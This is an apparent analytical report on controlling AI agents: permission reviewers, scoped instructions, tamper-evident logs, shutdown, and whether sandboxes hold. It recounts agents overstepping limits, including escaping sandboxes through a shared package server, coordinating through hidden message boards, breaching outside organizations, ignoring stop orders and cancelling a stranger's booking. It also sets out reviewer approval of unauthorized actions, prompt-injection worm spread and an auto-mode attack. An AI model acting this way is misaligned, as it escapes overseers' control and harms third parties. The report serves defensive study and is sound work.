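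The miss rate in the August test was lower, at 11%, but that test used a different set of commands. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overeager cases. By comparison, testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands missed 86.4%. Anthropic nevertheless says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and someone who reads every command may lose protection by switching to it.

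In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show that automatic reviewers' decisions depend heavily on what the user says. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as deleting old files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, first with the original request and then with an added sentence stating the permitted scope.

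| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved (original; scope stated) | Authorized actions blocked (original; scope stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%; 8% | 42%; 2% |
| Codex | 92%; 20–26% | 10%; 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%; 20% | 29%; 2% |

The high rates are partly due to the test's design. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so a person with the same information could not have known it either. The results are a poor estimate of everyday error, but they show that a reviewer cannot enforce an unstated limit. Stronger models did not fix this. Decisions also varied between runs, with Claude Code's reviewer approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three passes.

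Stating the scope helped the agents as well as the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A user could get some of this benefit by asking the catering assistant to "delete only the duplicate notes you created this week" rather than "tidy up". However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will sometimes leave out an important limit.

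### Matching the control to the user

Anthropic relies on developers, but not office workers, to judge shell commands. An office worker asked to approve a command that finds and removes every temporary file has no good way to tell whether it is safe. Anthropic argues that administrators should instead give such users a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions, like Cowork's virtual machine.

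The argument is stronger for office workers than for developers. Developers can judge a command, but the surveys suggest that many often don't try. Plain language would help office workers understand a request, yet Yan's participants had plain descriptions and still approved many excessive actions. For both groups, it seems best to let the sandbox handle routine work and save prompts for a few decisions the user can judge, such as whether to pay an invoice or send a message to someone new. Developers can reasonably have more power to make exceptions if they use it rarely.

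### What to log

No reviewer catches everything, so people need logs to find out what an agent did. Pirch and colleagues recommend recording incoming and outgoing messages, how prompts are constructed, tool calls, permission checks, network requests and credential use. They also recommend recording newly installed skills and changes to memory, which can affect behaviour long after the session that caused them.

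Ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. OpenAI therefore exports Codex's records of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections to a central system. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alarm, another AI agent compares it with these records, and the security team reviews the analysis. If the catering assistant deleted a folder, its log could show whether the user had requested the deletion and whether a person or an automatic reviewer had approved it.

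The agent must not be able to change its own log, because the log matters most when the agent has gone wrong. A hijacked agent could erase the evidence, and even one that hasn't been hijacked could delete the log while clearing disk space. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a plain text file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Their attempt to tamper with the log succeeded on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, and failed only on Nanobot. They recommend that only the runtime be able to write to the log, and that storage be append-only or tamper-evident.

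One way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its entries with hashes. For each new entry eₙ, the runtime computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Changing or removing an earlier entry then changes every later hash. An attacker who controls the whole computer could recalculate the chain, so the runtime has to send the latest hash, or preferably the entries themselves, to another machine as it works.

A complete log also creates a privacy risk because it may contain the user's email and any password that appears in a tool's output. Pirch and colleagues advise developers to log selectively and restrict who can read the logs. To keep secrets out of its prompts and logs, OpenClaw now stores references to them instead of the secrets themselves.

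### How isolation hides activity

Endpoint detection software cannot monitor programs inside Cowork's virtual machine. It gets its data on new programs and opened files from the host's kernel, but programs in the virtual machine start other programs and open files through the guest kernel. The software may still detect network connections and changes to shared folders, but not which program caused them.

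A company could install monitoring software inside the guest, but an agent that gained full control of the guest could switch that software off. The runtime can instead report each tool call from the host, but it records only the command it sent, not everything the program did. Anthropic's event logs for Cowork help an investigation but arrive too late to stop an action in progress. A process sandbox such as Codex's leaves programs visible to the host's security software, so a company that relies on live monitoring may have good reason to accept its weaker isolation.

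### Undo and shutdown

Being able to undo an agent's actions reduces the harm from a wrong approval and can also lead to better decisions. When the approver blocks a command, the test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls it back and tells the agent why. Sandlock holds file changes in a separate layer until someone accepts them. A user can then judge a list of changed files, which is much easier than predicting what a command will do. Simpler measures also help, such as moving deleted mail to a trash folder or keeping backups that the agent's account cannot reach.

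Software cannot take back a payment, a public post or an email that someone has already read, so these actions need a check beforehand. An action that can be undone is not necessarily one the user authorized. Yang and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions it had identified as unauthorized, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

Shutdown has to work without the model's cooperation. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. A message typed into the chat is only more text for the model to interpret, and the model may not read it until the current step ends. A reliable stop control belongs in the runtime or the operating system. It should end the agent's process and every program the agent has started,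 including sub-agents, and cancel its scheduled jobs.

Ending the local process may not stop work that the agent has already handed to a remote service. Revoking the agent's credentials prevents further requests. This is easier if the agent has its own token, as Cowork does, because the user stays logged in. Stopping mid-task can, for example, leave a folder with half its files moved, so shutdown works best together with undo. Before restarting the agent, the user should check its memory and settings for injected instructions, which would otherwise load again.

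## Whether isolation holds against capable models

Operators can stop an agent from outside only while it is still inside its isolation boundary. Sandboxes and virtual machines were designed to contain hostile programs, which follow fixed code, and to delay human attackers, who have limited time and money. The program inside may now be a model that can find unknown software flaws by itself, working for hours in many copies at once.

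An early sign that isolation may not hold came in April 2026. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, a simulated user asked Claude Mythos Preview to get out of a container and send a message, and a researcher learned that it had succeeded when the email arrived (CoSAI (2026)). The model also posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic did not count this as a full escape because the model did not reach its own parameters or any internal system. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems during tests.

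### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests models in containers, and in many of these runs the agents are supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. In spring 2026 the containers could still reach a shared package server, which agents used to install software, and that server could reach the internet. Isolation failed at this exception to the network block, through previously unknown flaws. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

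| Date in 2026 | What the agents did or reached | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the package server | No response |
| 26 May | The internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity around then, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp its significance |
| 26–27 June | Administrator access to the package server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue |
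| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 July | The internet again | Testing continued |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect them with Hugging Face |

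The alert that ended the activity came 54 days after agents first reached the internet and eight days after they entered Hugging Face's systems. It concerned OpenAI's own network, and Hugging Face had already found the intrusion by then. Moody (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had also used an old German-language wiki as a message board in May, and that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for months before it became public.

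Security specialists disagree about how much skill the escape took. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, who thinks that a freely available model from 2025 could have done something similar in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Ptacek wrote this in July, before OpenAI published its full account. That account partly supports his claim. Many containers shared one credential for the package server, and on 19 July the agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched. But the agents also found several flaws in the package server that its developer had not known about. The direct network block held on 9 July, when an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly and failed, and got out only through the package server.

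OpenAI responded by removing the package server from this environment, requiring a microVM for every such workload and, at first, denying all outgoing connections. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing that involves tool use by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors when it already had the incident's records.

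### Anthropic's tests on an open network

Anthropic set Claude exercises in which it had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was due to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The network block was missing from the start, so no isolation boundary failed.

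Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package repository removed it about an hour later. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

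The search had missed some connected runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious. Since then, Anthropic has hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. It later concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after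 stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the recreation, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Claude Code's automatic reviewer does not read the agent's explanations, but it would have blocked only two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

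The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own testing. In ten of 122 runs of one exercise, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, according to the institute's report, quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two.

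### What the incidents imply for personal agents

The catering assistant works under very different conditions from the agents in these tests. Its user wants an invoice checked, whereas those agents were told to break into something. They also ran without the safeguards of released products, and often for a long time. Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. An agent can usually finish checking an invoice, but OpenAI's test included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198.

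OpenAI measured part of this difference with a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual runtime and system prompt. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate, since a hundredfold fall from 50% would leave 0.5%. The result is also weak evidence about OpenClaw, whose users run the same models with a different runtime and a system prompt assembled from their own files.

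The models differ less than the settings do. The main model in OpenAI's incident was an internal prototype, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, reproduced part of the attack. CoSAI reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also left a test sandbox in August to fetch benchmark answers from GitHub. A personal agent running an open-weight model doesn't come with a provider's classifier to check its output, so the user would have to add one. An ordinary errand doesn't give an agent a hostile goal, but prompt injection could.

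The most relevant case for personal agents occurred in August, when, according to CoSAI, a consumer agent powered by Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation in a gym's booking system without being asked. The gym's software did not check whose booking a caller was changing. The agent did not escape its isolation, and a stronger sandbox would have made no difference because the agent was allowed to contact the gym. Like Anthropic's finding that Claude models guessed at missing passwords, the case suggests that an agent with a harmless task may still use whatever security weakness it finds.

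### Green's argument about shared channels

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through a service they share. He starts with a case at OpenAI, where separately sandboxed agents could all read from and write to one package server and used it as a message board. They left instructions there for one another, and these changed what other agents did.

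Green then extends the example to personal agents, which also run separately but share email, Slack, documents and WhatsApp. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on a prompt injection that contains instructions to copy itself, though Green knows of no case outside the laboratory. In the passage that Willison quotes, Green calls the hijacking text and the agent that forwards it "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads by itself between computers. The worm could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed, because each message would travel through a channel the agent was allowed to use.

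The first half of the argument is sound. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it cannot separate two agents that are both allowed to use the same mailbox or document. The leak through Cowork's approved domain also used a permitted channel. Green's comparison is weaker on how readily personal agents would obey. OpenAI's agents were stuck on their tasks and looking for help, and OpenAI thinks they learned to communicate from training in which agents worked together. Even so, some read the board and declined to take part, while one that had stopped because it doubted it had permission went ahead after another agent posted an approval.

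Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent infects,

R = n × p

where n is the number of other agents that read its messages and p is the chance that a message both hijacks the reader and makes it send the text on. The worm grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Suppose each agent can write to 50 others. The worm then needs p to exceed 2%. Gray Swan's figure for one strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was 4.7%, which would give an R of about 2.4 if every hijacked agent forwarded the message. The 0.1% measured for Claude Fable 5.1 would give 0.05. These rates come from different benchmarks, and neither test required the agent to forward anything, so they only indicate the scale. They do suggest that a worm is plausible among agents with weaker models and unlikely, for now, among those with the most resistant ones. An attacker who sends many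 versions of the text would raise p.

The formula also shows which protections matter. Limiting an agent to fixed recipients and requiring confirmation before it sends a message both reduce n, and labels that follow untrusted text into outgoing messages reduce p. A stronger virtual machine changes neither n nor p, but it does limit what the worm can do on each computer it reaches.

Green also gives a reason to doubt that the labs have solved the simpler problem of keeping agents off the internet. In late September, a month after describing its fixes, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had again found a way to contact an outside chatbot.

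### Mature software and its surroundings

Anthropic's experience with its products is more encouraging, because the widely used isolation software in them held and only the company's own proxy failed. Anthropic says the isolation software, gVisor and seccomp, held because well-resourced attackers had tested it for years before agents existed. Modal, a cloud company whose platform OpenAI's agents also used, gave a similar account. A customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet, but Modal's chief technology officer said Modal's own isolation had held.

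Trail of Bits, however, concluded after a test that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The firm attributes this to the amount of code that such a machine exposes, and notes that even a simulated display adds to it.

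These findings are compatible. Anthropic describes software that has not failed in ordinary use, where few agents have tried to break it, while Trail of Bits had a specialised model try to break virtual machine software. The virtual machines may also differ. A microVM omits most simulated devices, including the display, which removes some of the code that Trail of Bits warns about. This is a good reason to prefer a microVM for an agent that might become hostile, but does not show that it would withstand the same model.

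Age and wide use alone also don't make software a reliable security boundary. OpenAI relied on an established commercial package server, made by JFrog, as part of a security boundary, although the server's purpose was to deliver software conveniently. Mature isolation software can also fail because of the rules its users write. CoSAI describes a test of nine leading models against a sandbox that combined Landlock, Docker and seccomp. Some models found a gap in the seccomp rules, of a kind that the Linux kernel's documentation has warned about for a decade. Newer models tried more of the standard attacks but did not find that gap. CoSAI suggests that safety training may be suppressing such discoveries, and warns that anyone can remove this training from an open-weight model.

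The alternatives to isolation can fail too. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, according to Willison. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the automatic reviewer stopped Claude from doing so. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials.

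### Tests of willingness to leave a sandbox

Training may reduce how often a model tries to escape its sandbox. Anthropic recreated the exercise from the Mythos 5 incident and also gave its models tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking a sandbox's boundary. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most likely to try to escape.

This kind of test measures how often a model tries to cross a boundary. A model that rarely tries may still succeed when it does, so a low rate doesn't justify leaving a known opening in place.

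### Telling a good sandbox from a bad one

Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that nobody can tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Several kinds of test exist, but each covers less than a buyer would want to know.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the kernel functions a sandbox exposes | How much code an attacker could try to exploit | Whether that code has a usable flaw |
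| Scripted attacks, such as Pirch and colleagues' 16 scenarios | Whether protections against known attacks are in place | Attacks that nobody has scripted |
| Telling a capable model to break out | Whether that model can do it in the time allowed | Longer attempts and later models |
| Giving a model a task that it can complete only by leaving the sandbox | How often it tries to leave | Whether a sound sandbox would hold |

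CoSAI's recommendations come closest to an industry baseline. They include isolation enforced by the operating system, short-lived credentials and a deadline for installing security fixes. CoSAI also recommends treating every permitted connection, including the one to the model's provider, as a possible leak. Some of these measures are not yet standard even at the leading laboratories. CoSAI points out that Anthropic's published security goals still included allowlists for outgoing traffic in July.

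Two of CoSAI's recommendations address the 2026 failures. Before each run, software should check that the sandbox enforces its rules, for example by trying to open a connection that should fail. This would probably have exposed Anthropic's open network before the first exercise. The sandbox should also raise an alarm when it blocks something, because an agent that keeps testing its limits may eventually find a gap. OpenAI's experience in June shows that someone must also be responsible for acting on the alarm.

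A baseline like this lists protections but does not measure how long they would withstand an attack. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. A comparable rating for a sandbox would include the model that attacked it, the computing time and number of attempts the model had, and the sandbox version and settings tested.

Even if a model fails to break out in n independent attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so a hundred failures are compatible with a rate of 3%. The attempts also would not show whether the next model could break out, so a laboratory would have to repeat them whenever a stronger model appeared or the sandbox changed. Users who install the sandbox with different settings would also need the check before each run, because the grade would apply only to the settings that were tested.
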